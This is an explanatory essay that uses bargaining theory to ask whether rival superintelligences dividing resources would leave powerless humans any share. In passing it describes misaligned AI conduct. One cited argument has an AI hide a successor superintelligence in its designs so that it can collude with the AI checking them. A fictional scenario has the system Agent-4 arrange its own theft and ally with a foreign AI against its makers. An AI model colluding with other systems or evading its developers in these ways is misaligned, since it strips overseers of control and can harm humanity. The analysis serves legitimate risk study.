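# Disagreement Points in Bargains Between AI Systems, and Whether Powerless Humans Would Get a Share

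## What would rival AI systems bargain over, and who could be left out?

Some AI researchers expect that the world will one day hold several superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any human) with different goals. These systems could fight, or they could agree to divide whatever they were competing for, and it is not obvious where that would leave everyone else. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, gives a pessimistic answer. In point 34, Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity, and thinks the natural and obvious equilibrium is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". An equilibrium is a state in which no party gains by changing its own conduct alone. He gives one reason in passing, that humans cannot reason reliably about the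 code of such systems.

That is an assertion of two or three lines, without a model. Bargaining theory, the part of game theory that studies how parties divide the gains from an agreement, can be used to examine it. In this theory, the outcome depends heavily on what each party would have if the talks failed. Humans who would have nothing in that case seem to be in a weak position, though how weak depends on details that the short version of the claim leaves out.

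Nobody has observed AI systems dividing the world between them, so the arguments on every side rest on models, analogies with states that go to war, and a few simulations and stories.

### What there is to divide

Rival AI systems would bargain first over computing, because they run on it. Computing depends on electricity, chip factories, materials and land, and humans need several of these too. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, a preprint that models a bargain between humans and AI, points out that an AI able to outbid humans for land, energy and materials leaves them with less, even without a war. Even the economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni cites as an optimist about human work, concedes that if energy can be turned into more computing, starving humans to make more AI could be profitable.

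AI systems might also bargain over the resources of space. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an article on how bargaining between AI systems might break down, works through a case of two actors bargaining over territory and suggests picturing them as AI systems dividing the resources of space. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) tells a fictional story of such a deal. An American system called Agent-4, whose goals conflict with those of its makers, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and then allies itself with the Chinese system Deep-1. Agent-4 brings better algorithms, Deep-1 brings computing power and political cover, and the two combine in something like a corporate merger. According to a reader's comment on the story on the forum LessWrong, a later treaty caps Agent-4 at 25% of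 the resources of space and Deep-1's successor at 50%. The rest is distributed through human channels, such as companies that buy the right to mine asteroids.

A settlement that gives humans a share is fairly easy to imagine, but the humans in that story are far from powerless. When Agent-4 first considers a deal with them, they still run large data centres and have their own AI system, which looks increasingly trustworthy.

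Less obviously, AI systems could bargain over the goals of a successor. If two AI systems build a third that is more capable than either, its goals will shape how it uses everything it later controls. Point 35 of *AGI Ruin* describes how an AI that designs tiny machines could hide in its blueprints the code for a new superintelligence, one that will visibly split the universe between the designer and the AI that checks the designs. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses a milder case, in which rival human developers build one joint system and must agree on how it will trade off their aims. A bargain over goals could be the most lasting kind, because a successor built to serve two sets of goals would have no reason of its own to add a third.

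### Why rivals can both gain by settling

Political scientists have a standard argument for why enemies should be able to find a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) illustrates it with two people dividing $100. Each can refuse to negotiate and fight instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. The costs of fighting create this range of bargains even when one side is much stronger.

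*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) uses a slightly different form that suits resources better. Fighting destroys a fraction *d* of whatever is at stake, and the winner takes what remains. A side that wins with probability *p* can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from a fight, and its opponent can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *d*, so a deal leaves *d* more to divide than a fight does. The odds of victory affect where the range of acceptable deals lies, but not its width.

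In a hypothetical example, two AI systems, A and B, bargain over one unit of resources, and conflict would waste half of it. If A would win with probability 0.6, then by Powell's formula A can expect 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from conflict, B can expect 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and humans get 0.

A *payoff* is a number for how well an outcome serves a party's goals. In this example, it is the share of resources the party holds. Saying that an AI system has goals need not imply anything about its inner life. Mohseni assumes only that AI systems act as if they pursued goals, and that those goals can differ from the ones their developers intended. The *disagreement point* is the set of payoffs the parties get if they reach no agreement, here (0.3, 0.2, 0) for A, B and humans. Each party's payoff at that point is its *fallback*. The *surplus* is the total payoff from agreement minus the sum of the fallbacks, here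 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

A will refuse any deal that gives it less than 0.3, and B will refuse any that gives it less than 0.2. A deal has to meet only these two conditions, which the table applies to a few divisions.

| Outcome | A | B | Humans | Wasted | Would A and B both accept it over conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | (this is the fallback) |
| Split by odds of victory | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
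| A squeezed too hard | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | No, A fights |
| Humans get some | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | Yes |
| Humans get the whole surplus | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | Just barely: both are indifferent |

Neither condition involves humans, so A and B don't have to leave them anything, though they could give humans up to 0.5 and still do no worse than by fighting. But in the fourth row, where humans hold 0.3, A and B would both gain by taking that share back and dividing it between them, and the humans in this example have no means to stop them. A lasting human share would need some further support, such as something humans own or can do, an AI system whose own payoff rises with human welfare, or a norm that A and B both follow.

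Assuming that rational parties will pick an efficient outcome doesn't settle whether humans get a share. An outcome is efficient, or on the *Pareto frontier*, if nobody can gain from changing it without somebody else losing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when AI systems interact, defines conflict as any outcome off that frontier in a setting where the parties' aims partly clash and partly coincide. By that definition, there is no conflict if A gets 0.6, B gets 0.4 and humans get 0. There is also none if A gets 0.4, B gets 0.3 and humans get 0.3, because A and B can improve on that division only at human expense. But if humans don't count as a party, the second division is inefficient, since A and B could split the humans' 0.3 between them. We therefore have to settle whose losses count before we can judge whether a division is efficient.

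### Threats, commitments and coalitions

A *threat* is a conditional promise to harm another party, and it is credible only if the party making it would carry it out. Suppose A announces that it will fight unless it gets 0.7. If B believes this, B should give in, because 0.3 is better than the 0.2 it can expect from conflict. But suppose B offers 0.6 instead. A would do better by taking 0.6 than by fighting for 0.3, and B can work this out, so the threat is weak.

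A *commitment*, a restriction on one's own future choices that others can rely on, changes this. If A had already bound itself, in a way B could check, to refuse anything under 0.7, B would have to choose between accepting 0.3 and getting 0.2 by refusing. Commitments can also prevent a bargain. If A is bound to refuse less than 0.7 and B to refuse less than 0.5, their demands add up to 1.2 when there is only 1 to share, so they fight even though both would have done better by dividing it.

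The Center on Long-Term Risk takes this possibility seriously for AI systems. A system might acquire a fixed habit of rejecting offers it considers unfair through training, by imitating humans, or because its developers built it in. Two systems trained separately could easily have different standards of fairness. On this view, greater intelligence would not necessarily help, because the systems would also have to bargain over which of two reasonable standards to use, and one of them would lose. The Center allows that the systems might reason their way to a shared standard, but sees no guarantee of it.

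Finally, a *coalition* is a group of parties that can act together and divide what it obtains. A alone can obtain 0.3, B alone can obtain 0.2, and A and B together can obtain the full 1. Humans alone obtain 0. The example also assumes that humans don't change what a coalition obtains by joining it, so A with human help still gets 0.3, and A and B with human help still get 1. If human help raised any of these figures, humans would have something to offer in exchange for a share.

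### What a party had before, and what it can fall back on

Bargaining theory in this form is about what parties will accept, so past holdings matter only if they survive a breakdown of talks. Humans can therefore start at zero even though they currently hold nearly everything the AI systems would be dividing, which would seem odd in a theory of fair dealing.

Mohseni distinguishes a party's *no-interaction baseline* from its disagreement point. The baseline is what the party would have if the other had never existed, which for humans means their situation before AI. The disagreement point is what the party gets if both exist and fail to agree. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point. Where one side can impose costs on the other, the weaker side's disagreement point may be well below its baseline. An agreement can then be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both, yet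 leave the weaker side worse off than if the other had never existed.

If the single unit stands for what humans held before AI, their baseline is 1 and their fallback is 0, and none of the conditions on the deal depend on that baseline. An AI system's baseline and fallback can differ too. If A had never existed, B could have taken the whole unit, so B's baseline is also 1. B may still settle for 0.4, because its alternative is now a fight worth 0.2.

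The human fallback of 0 is open to question, though. In Mohseni's model, humans lose some fraction of their earlier payoff when bargaining fails, and the running example assumes they lose all of it. If AI systems could get everything they wanted without touching what humans have, humans would lose nothing, and their fallback would equal the baseline. Mohseni accepts this but replies that a loss requires only that AI systems want the resources humans hold, which they will if their goals are insatiable, meaning that more resources always serve them further. The argument assumes that real systems would have such goals, but nobody has demonstrated this. A fallback of 0 is best read as the hard case, chosen because it makes Yudkowsky's claim as strong as possible.

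Mohseni uses the baseline because people who hope for a partnership between humans and AI hope to be better off than before. The baseline doesn't measure what humans deserve, and he notes that a standard of fair division could judge some outcomes differently.

### What the example simplifies

The example treats A, B and humanity as single parties, though people's fallbacks differ, as a shipping magnate's would from a subsistence farmer's. An AI system may also consist of thousands of copies or several variants. Fearon makes the same simplification about states. He acknowledges that leaders may go to war because they enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, but he sets such cases aside to see what other causes of war remain. A human "share" of 0.3 could likewise mean a decent life for everybody or a fortune for a few people whom A finds useful.

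The example of A and B also assumes that their goals stay fixed while they bargain and that both estimate the odds correctly. Over-confidence narrows the room for a deal. In Fearon's $100 case, two sides that are both certain of victory each value a fight at $80, so no split of the $100 can satisfy both. Over-confidence is less of an obstacle for A and B because conflict would destroy so much. Even if both were sure of winning, each would expect only 0.5 from conflict, which an even split would match.

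Computing and energy can be divided, more or less, but the goals of a successor system may not be, if A's aims and B's do not mix. Powell argues that even when a prize is indivisible, there are deals both sides prefer to fighting, because they can draw lots for it. A lottery that gave A's goals a 60% chance would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, the same as a split based on their odds of victory. The difficulty, in his view, is that the loser may not honour the draw.

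The example's largest assumption is that A and B are beyond human control, which many people reject. Mohseni cites the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who holds that AI systems will stay subservient however intelligent they become, because humans set their goals. If he is right, the bargain is between the people who direct the systems, and the question is whether they would give everybody else a share.

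The systems might also fail to reach a settlement. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports on language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, playing simulated games of international security. All of the observed games with a finite horizon ended in conflict. Theory predicts this, because nobody has a reason to hold back in the last round, so nobody has one in the round before, and so on back to the start. The wars came almost immediately, after an average of only 0.02 peaceful periods in the basic version and 0.03 when the models could communicate. Small games between present-day models are weak evidence about superintelligences that might be able to inspect one another's code, but they are a reason not to take a settlement for granted. Whether A and B settle would make no difference to the humans in the standing example, who hold nothing after a war and are promised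 nothing by a peace.

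## How does bargaining theory divide the gains between two AI systems?

A and B would both accept any deal that gives A between 0.3 and 0.8 and B the rest over conflict, and both have a lot to gain or lose within this range. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to pick a single point in such a range. He defined a solution as the amount of satisfaction each side should expect from the opportunity to bargain, and derived it from a few general conditions without describing any haggling.

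Nash's idealised bargainers are highly rational and equally good at bargaining, and each knows the other's preferences completely. Neither can affect the other's welfare without consent. That last assumption suits two traders better than two AI systems that might go to war, and he dropped it in later work on threats.

### Nash's rule

Nash measured payoffs in a way that captures attitudes to risk. On his scale, a party is indifferent between a guaranteed payoff of 0.5 and a fair coin toss between payoffs of 0 and 1. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. He also let the parties agree to lotteries, so any lottery between two possible outcomes is itself a possible outcome.

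Nash then set out conditions for a reasonable solution. The parties should never settle on an outcome when another would be better for both. If their situations are perfectly symmetrical, they should get equal payoffs, which was his way of expressing equal bargaining skill. Changing the arbitrary units used to measure payoffs should not affect the deal.

The remaining condition, called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, is more contentious. If the parties would choose a certain deal from a large set of options, they should still choose it when some of the other options are removed.

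Only one rule meets all of these conditions. It chooses the possible outcome with the largest product of A's gain over its fallback and B's gain over its fallback. In the running example, the two gains add up to the surplus of 0.5, so if A gains *g*, B gains 0.5 − *g*. The product *g*(0.5 − *g*) is largest when *g* is 0.25, which gives A 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 and B 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45. A split by the odds of victory, 0.6 to 0.4, gives a slightly smaller product, 0.06 instead of 0.0625.

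The Nash product doesn't include humans' gains. Anything A and B left to humans would come out of A's or B's gains, so a bargain between only these two leaves humans nothing. Adding humans as a third party raises separate problems.

To show why conditions about symmetry and efficiency lead to a product, Nash sets both fallbacks to zero and chooses units so that the outcome with the largest product of payoffs becomes (1, 1). No possible outcome can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between that outcome and (1, 1) could produce a product above 1. All the possible outcomes therefore fit inside a symmetrical square with one edge along the line where payoffs total 2. If everything in the square were possible, efficiency and symmetry would force the parties to choose (1, 1). Removing the impossible outcomes doesn't remove (1, 1), so by independence they still choose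 it.

One advantage of Nash's rule for bargains between AI systems is that nobody has to compare the two parties' payoffs. In Nash's example, Bill trades Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the values Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, but each man's gain is measured on his own scale, so Bill hasn't necessarily done better. If A wanted to prove theorems and B wanted to build bridges, the rule would work without anyone deciding how many theorems are worth a bridge.

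### Unequal bargaining weights

Equal skill is probably the easiest of Nash's conditions to doubt for AI systems, since one system might be much more capable than the other. Without it, the other conditions allow a family of weighted rules. Give A a weight *w* between 0 and 1, give B the weight 1 − *w*, and choose the division that maximises

(A's gain)^*w* × (B's gain)^(1 − *w*).

When the parties are dividing a fixed amount, as here, A's share of the surplus is *w*, so A ends up with 0.3 + 0.5*w*. A weight of 0.5 gives A 0.55, as in Nash's solution, and a weight of 0.7 gives A 0.65 and B 0.35. The split by odds of victory corresponds to a weight of 0.6.

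The weighted rule can reproduce any division that leaves both parties above their fallbacks if the weight is chosen to fit, so it predicts very little until somebody can say where the weight comes from. Calling the weight "bargaining power" doesn't help if the only evidence of that power is the deal itself.

### Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative

Other economists objected to independence. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced it with a *monotonicity* condition and showed that the resulting four axioms also lead to a unique solution. Suppose the possible agreements change so that, whatever payoff one party might insist on, the other party could get at least as much as before. Then the other party should not end up worse off.

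Nash's rule can lower a party's payoff even when that party's options improve. Suppose A and B have fallbacks of zero and can get 0.75 each by working together. They could also give 1 to either one and 0 to the other, or hold a lottery over any of these outcomes. Nash's rule picks 0.75 each. Now a new technology adds an outcome worth 1 to A and 0.7 to B. For any payoff A insists on, B can now get at least as much as before. But the product of their payoffs is 0.7 at the new outcome and about 0.56 at the old one, so Nash's rule picks the new outcome and B's payoff falls to 0.7.

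Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, both would rise to about 0.77. Under this rule, the parties choose the best outcome that gives each the same percentage of its best possible gain, meaning the most it could gain if the other got only its fallback.

The two rules give the same split in the running example. A could gain at most 0.5, by taking 0.8 and leaving B its 0.2, and B could also gain at most 0.5, by taking 0.7 and leaving A its 0.3. Because their maximum gains are equal, their actual gains are equal too, so A again gets 0.55 and B gets 0.45.

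The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules give different results when one party has limited wants. Suppose both fallbacks are zero and B's project can use only half of the resources. Nash's rule gives each party half. B's limit doesn't affect this result, because it only removes outcomes that the parties would not have chosen anyway. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of its best possible gain. A's best possible gain is 1 and B's is 0.5, so A must gain twice as much as B. A therefore gets two thirds of the resources and B gets one third, which is two thirds of the best possible payoff for each. B gets less than the half that would have satisfied it completely, and A gets more than half because it wants more.

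How much this matters depends on whether the parties can pay each other. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates the difference with two hot-dog vendors who choose each day between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1. If they go to the same place, they split the customers equally. Without an agreement, both go to the beach, where the first earns $300 and the second earns $100. Their combined earnings would be highest, at $680, if the first vendor had the beach to itself, but the second would then earn only $80 at the airport.

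If the vendors can't pay each other, under Nash's rule they toss a coin for the beach and earn $420 and $140 on average. If they can, the first vendor takes the beach every day and pays the second $160. They then earn $440 and $240, which is $140 more than each would earn at the fallback. Kalai and Kalai note that when such payments are possible, all the major bargaining and arbitration solutions agree for any given fallback, because they all raise both payoffs by the same amount.

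The standing example is of this kind, since A and B each value every additional unit of resources the same, however much they already have. Real AI systems might not fit it. Kalai and Kalai note that their solution needs binding agreements with payments and risk-neutral parties, and they do not think one solution suits every situation. If A and B were bargaining over something for which neither could compensate the other, such as the goals of a successor, the choice of rule could matter again.

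### Threats that change the fallbacks

So far we have treated 0.3 and 0.2 as fixed results of a war. But A and B could change them, for example by building more destructive weapons or hardening their own data centres. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extends his bargaining theory to situations where threats matter, while still assuming that the parties can enforce whatever they agree.

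Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, describe how this works when payoffs can move freely between the parties. Each party first declares what it will do if the talks fail, and these declarations set the disagreement point. The parties then act together to make the total as large as possible and split the gain equally. A therefore gets its own fallback plus half the surplus:

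A's fallback + ½ × (total − A's fallback − B's fallback) = ½ × (total + A's fallback − B's fallback).

The two fallbacks affect the result only through their difference. A can therefore gain from a threat that would hurt A, as long as it would hurt B more. The table shows some possibilities in the standing example, where the total is 1.

| What failure of the talks would mean | A's fallback | B's fallback | A gets | B gets |
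|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original war | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| A war that costs each side 0.1 more | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| A war that costs A 0.05 more and B 0.15 more | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| A war that costs A 0.15 more and B 0.05 more | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A war that destroys 90% of everything | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The last row follows from Powell's formula, in which the two fallbacks differ by (2*p* − 1)(1 − *d*), where *p* is A's chance of victory and *d* is the fraction destroyed. A therefore gets ½ + (*p* − ½)(1 − *d*). If war destroyed nothing, A would get 0.6, its chance of victory. As the destruction grows, A's share approaches one half, so the weaker side has a reason to make war more destructive. Threatening a war that destroys 90% instead of 50% would raise B's share of a peaceful deal by 0.04, but if that war broke out, B would get 0.04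 instead of 0.2.

Threat power can be hard to spot. *Cooperative Strategic Games*, an earlier working paper by Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), has an example in which two players can earn at most 3 between them. Each can guarantee itself 0 and no more, and the set of possible payoffs is symmetric. Under Nash's theory, one player gets 2 and the other gets 1, rather than 1.5 each, because the first has a move that keeps it exactly 1 ahead, whatever the other does.

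The theory relies on parties carrying out threats even when they would regret it. In another game that Kohlberg and Neyman analyse, player 1 can either cooperate or wreck the game. If player 1 cooperates, player 2 chooses whether they get 1 and 5 or 2 and 4. If player 1 wrecks the game, both get 0. Without an agreement, player 2 has no reason to fear wrecking, because it would leave player 1 worse off, and the players end up with 1 and 5. In Nash's theory, player 1 threatens to wreck the game anyway, and player 2 gives up part of its payoff in return for cooperation, so that each gets 3. If wrecking left player 1 with −1 instead of 0, the solution would be 2.5 and 3.5. So a threat gains a player less when carrying it out would hurt that player more, but it can still be worth making.

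Player 2 in this game does much worse by bargaining under threat than it would have done with no bargain. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) makes the general point that when the parties choose their fallbacks as threats, Nash's solution can leave someone worse off than an equilibrium without any agreement. The paper studies bargains between agents in parts of the universe so distant that they can never communicate. Nobody makes explicit threats in that setting, so Treutlein doubts that coercion should count, but he leaves the choice of disagreement point open.

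For A and B, the choice depends on whether they can commit in advance to carrying out their threats. If they can, the 0.3 and 0.2 in the standing example are only a starting point, and both sides will try to shift them before serious talks begin. If they can't, B can ignore any threat that A would drop when the time came. Rules proposed to make threats less profitable belong with the discussion of fairness norms.

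### Why self-interested parties might end up near these rules

Axioms describe what a reasonable solution would look like, but self-interested AI systems have no obligation to be reasonable in that sense. Nash saw the need for another argument, so *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), an early version of his paper on threats that he wrote for the RAND Corporation, derives the solution both from axioms and by modeling the negotiation itself as a game in which each party pursues its own interests.

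In the negotiation game, each party makes a demand. If the demands are compatible, both parties get what they asked for, and otherwise they get their fallbacks. This game has too many equilibria to single out one division. Any demands by A and B that add up to exactly 1 are an equilibrium, as long as each party's demand beats its fallback, because asking for more would ruin the deal and asking for less would give something away. Nash narrowed the possibilities by making the parties slightly unsure which pairs of demands were compatible. A party that raises its demand then gains a little more if the deal goes through, but runs a greater risk of ending up with its fallback. As the uncertainty shrinks towards zero, the demands that balance this trade-off for both parties approach the outcome with the largest product of gains.

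Treutlein suggests that two AI systems could also reach a compromise without negotiating. A solution that follows from plausible axioms could be a focal point, an outcome that parties converge on because it stands out. Each system might work out that Nash's rule is the obvious compromise and expect the other to do the same. However, Kalai and Smorodinsky's axioms are plausible too, and the two systems could favour different axioms.

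*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) contains the best-known model of the haggling itself. Two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next proposal. This can go on forever, but payoffs lose value with each round of delay. Each player has a discount factor, the fraction of a payoff's value that remains after a delay of one round. A patient player has a factor close to 1.

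To see how this settles the division, let *x* be what A gets when A makes the proposal, and write *a* and *b* for the discount factors of A and B. If B is proposing, A can always refuse and collect *x* a round later, which is worth *ax* to A now. B therefore offers A exactly *ax* and keeps 1 − *ax*. If A is proposing, B can refuse and get 1 − *ax* a round later, so A has to offer B *b*(1 − *ax*). A keeps the rest, so *x* = 1 − *b*(1 − *ax*), which rearranges to

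*x* = (1 − *b*) / (1 − *ab*).

The players agree at once because each can foresee the result of refusing. The first proposer gets about 0.53 of the gains if both players have a discount factor of 0.9, and about 0.503 if both have a factor of 0.99. The split approaches equality as the players lose less from delay.

Unequal patience has a much bigger effect. If A's discount factor is 0.99 and B's is 0.95, and A goes first, A gets 0.05 / 0.0595, or about 0.84. Faster talks wouldn't help B. If A and B exchanged thousands of offers in the time it takes the gains to lose 1% of their value to A and 5% to B, A would still get about 0.84, whoever went first. Nash's weighted rule gives the same split when A's weight is 0.84, so patience is one thing the weights might measure. An AI system that expected newer rivals to overtake it within months would be impatient, and it would do badly against one that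 could wait.

Rubinstein also considered players who each lose a fixed amount per round of delay, however much is at stake. If the first proposer loses less per round than the other player, it gets the whole pie, even if the difference is tiny. If it loses more, it gets only the amount the other player loses per round.

These precise predictions can break down when the parties can also choose how to treat each other during the talks, as two armed AI systems presumably could. Bargaining between patient parties may then have many equilibria. In some, they delay a deal for a long time, even though both are fully rational and neither has private information.

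### When a fallback does not count

In Rubinstein's basic model, refusing an offer leads only to another offer, never to war. There are two natural ways to add war to the model, and they divide the gains differently.

War might break out by accident while A and B are talking. Suppose that after each rejected offer there is a 10% chance that the talks collapse, leaving A with 0.3 and B with 0.2, and that delay does no other harm. The same calculation as before gives A about 0.563 if it proposes first and about 0.537 if B does. With a 1% chance of collapse, A gets about 0.551 or 0.549. As the risk shrinks, the shares approach 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B, which is Nash's solution with war as the disagreement point.

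Alternatively, war might happen only if one side decides to start it. War would then be what economists call an *outside option*, an alternative to a deal that a party can choose to take. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) criticised the common practice of using outside options as the disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula. Their analysis of strategic bargaining implies that an outside option affects the deal only if it is worth more to a bargainer than the deal they would get without it.

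Suppose that A and B are equally patient and that either can start the war whenever it is considering an offer. Without any war, each would get about 0.5. Neither can credibly threaten to fight, because war would give A only 0.3 and B only 0.2, so they split the unit equally even though A is stronger. If B doubled its fallback to 0.4, it would still get 0.5. If a stronger A could get 0.6 from war while B's fallback remained 0.2, A would accept no less than 0.6, and B would get 0.4. Nash's formula would treat the same war payoffs as disagreement payoffs and give A 0.7.

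Which of these models suits rival AI systems depends on how a war between them could start. If mistakes or runaway escalation could start one, the fallbacks affect every deal, but if only a deliberate decision could, modest fallbacks have no effect. In the running example the models' results differ by only 0.05, but the difference grows when the fallbacks are more unequal.

Binmore and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment, in which their prediction about outside options performed well compared with the usual formula. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied discount factors, outside options, the chance that the game would end and who moved first. Their results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and the outcomes were often inefficient. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted,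 and players who had one seemed to expect this. Still, where the theory predicted a larger difference between two situations, behaviour tended to differ more. The players were people, and AI systems might calculate more carefully, or they might have picked up human bargaining habits in training. It is therefore safer to predict which way patience or a better fallback would move a deal between A and B than to predict the exact shares.

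## Does a party with nothing to fall back on get nothing?

A party with nothing to fall back on can still get a share under the standard bargaining rules, so a fallback of zero doesn't by itself explain why humans get nothing from the bargain between A and B. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) studies variants of Nash's rule for any number of players. Every player starts from zero and stays there unless they all agree on an outcome, yet Nash's rule gives each of them something.

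What the humans in the standing example lack is a say, because A and B can strike their deal without them.

### When everyone has to agree

Suppose a deal takes effect only if A, B and humans all accept it, and otherwise the war goes ahead and leaves them with 0.3, 0.2 and 0. Nash's rule picks the division with the largest product of the three gains. The gains still add up to the surplus of 0.5, so the product is largest when they are equal, at about 0.167 each. A then gets about 0.467, B gets 0.367 and humans get 0.167. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the same answer, because the most each party could gain is the same, 0.5.

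Humans gain as much as A does, even though A is much stronger. The product includes only gains, so a deal that gave humans nothing would make it zero, however well A and B did. A better fallback would still help humans. If they could keep 0.1 through a war and nothing else changed, the surplus would be 0.4 and they would get 0.1 + 0.133 = 0.233.

Superintelligences would probably be better bargainers than humans, though. With bargaining weights of 0.45 each for A and B and 0.1 for humans, humans would get a tenth of the surplus, or 0.05. In Mohseni's model, humans' payoff falls towards their fallback as the AI's weight approaches 1, unless the AI has to leave them more to keep them working. So a right to refuse a deal may be worth very little to a poor negotiator.

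It also matters whether humans would ever use that right. If A and B made a final offer of 0.01, humans would do better to take it than to refuse and get 0. They could hold out for more only if they expected a refusal to bring another offer, as it does in Rubinstein's model of haggling.

### When two parties can manage without the third

In the standing example, A and B don't need human consent to make a deal. They can sign their own, which gives A 0.55 and B 0.45, and that deal becomes their fallback in any talks with humans. It already divides the whole unit, and including humans doesn't make the unit bigger, so the surplus from including them is zero and humans get nothing.

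| Situation | A | B | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A deal that all three must accept | 0.467 | 0.367 | 0.167 |
| A deal that A and B can make alone | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |

The human fallback is 0 in both deals. The deals differ in whether humans have *blocking power*, the ability to stop an agreement or reduce its value by refusing to take part.

Okada, in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in General n-Person Cooperative Games*, models the process of bargaining. In each round, a randomly chosen player proposes a group and a plan for it, and only the members of that group have to consent. After a rejection, there is a small risk that the talks end and all the players fend for themselves. Okada proves that everyone can settle on the Nash solution only if no smaller group would do better by leaving, assuming that those left behind would then bargain by Nash's rule too. This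 condition fails here because the three-party deal gives A and B a total of 0.833, and they could get 1 by leaving.

Humans might also have a little blocking power without a full veto. Suppose that leaving humans out would waste 0.1, so that A and B alone could get only 0.9, with 0.5 going to A and 0.4 to B. If that deal is their fallback, including humans yields a surplus of 0.1, and humans get a third of it, about 0.033.

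Economists disagree about treating a pair's deal as a fallback in this way. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) extends Nash's axioms to talks that groups as well as individuals can leave, and concludes that only individual fallbacks should be subtracted before the parties divide the gains. A group's payoff from leaving works like an outside option, which matters only if the group would otherwise leave. An equal three-way split of the surplus gives A and B 0.833 together, but they could get 0.9 by leaving, so humans have to accept less than an equal share.

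How much the weaker party gets depends on how a group that leaves can divide what it earns. Compte and Jehiel (2010), in *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution*, choose the division with the largest product of payoffs within the *core*, the set of divisions that no group could improve on by leaving. If A and B can make 0.9 alone, humans get 0.1, which is everything their participation adds. Vohra and Ray let a departing pair threaten only the split that Nash's rule would give it. In one of their examples, a pair of players can make 0.8 without the third, all three can make 1 together, and any player alone makes nothing. Compte and Jehiel's solution gives the third player 0.2. Vohra and Ray's gives the third player 0.3, one member of the pair 0.4 and the other 0.3. The member with 0.3 would like the pair to leave, but the two would divide their 0.8 equally, so the member who already has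 0.4 would gain nothing by going.

The table applies the three methods to the standing example.

| What A and B could get without humans | Human share if the pair's deal is a fallback | Human share under Compte and Jehiel | Human share under Vohra and Ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no better than war) | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 0.9 | 0.033 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

The last figure counts against the view that blocking power decides everything, since humans get 0.125 without having any. A might keep 0.55 while B gets 0.325, and A would gain nothing by leaving with B, because it would still get 0.55. But B could offer A 0.6 and keep 0.4, which would make both better off without humans. In Vohra and Ray's theory A can't count on that offer, because a pair that leaves always divides by Nash's rule. The human share therefore survives only if B can't commit in advance to a more generous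 split.

Vohra and Ray also start with all the parties bargaining together and ask who would break away. But A and B could just as well start by bargaining alone, and once they had settled on 0.55 and 0.45, neither would have a reason to bring in anyone else. For AI systems that can write binding contracts with each other, a human share of zero seems the safer prediction.

### Asking for very little

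Perhaps humans could get by on a share so small that A and B would hardly notice it. Suppose humans gain nothing from anything beyond 1% of the resources. If A and B need human consent, Nash's rule gives humans the full 1%, because they would get more than that without the limit. A and B divide the rest of the surplus and get 0.545 and 0.445. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of its best possible gain. Those gains are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01, so the fraction that uses up the surplus is 0.5 / 1.01, or just under a half, and humans get about 0.5% of the resources.

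If A and B don't need the humans' consent, both rules give the humans zero. Leaving the humans 1% would take only 0.005 from each of A and B, but A and B would get nothing in return.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky's 2024 essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, argues against the hope that a superintelligence would spare Earth because doing so would take so little of its resources. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with a shell to collect its energy. Leaving a gap that let sunlight through to Earth would reduce the energy it collects by about 4.5 parts in ten billion. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks. Even if Arnault gave money away at random, he would run out long before he had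 funded every possible $77 project, so any particular one would probably get nothing.

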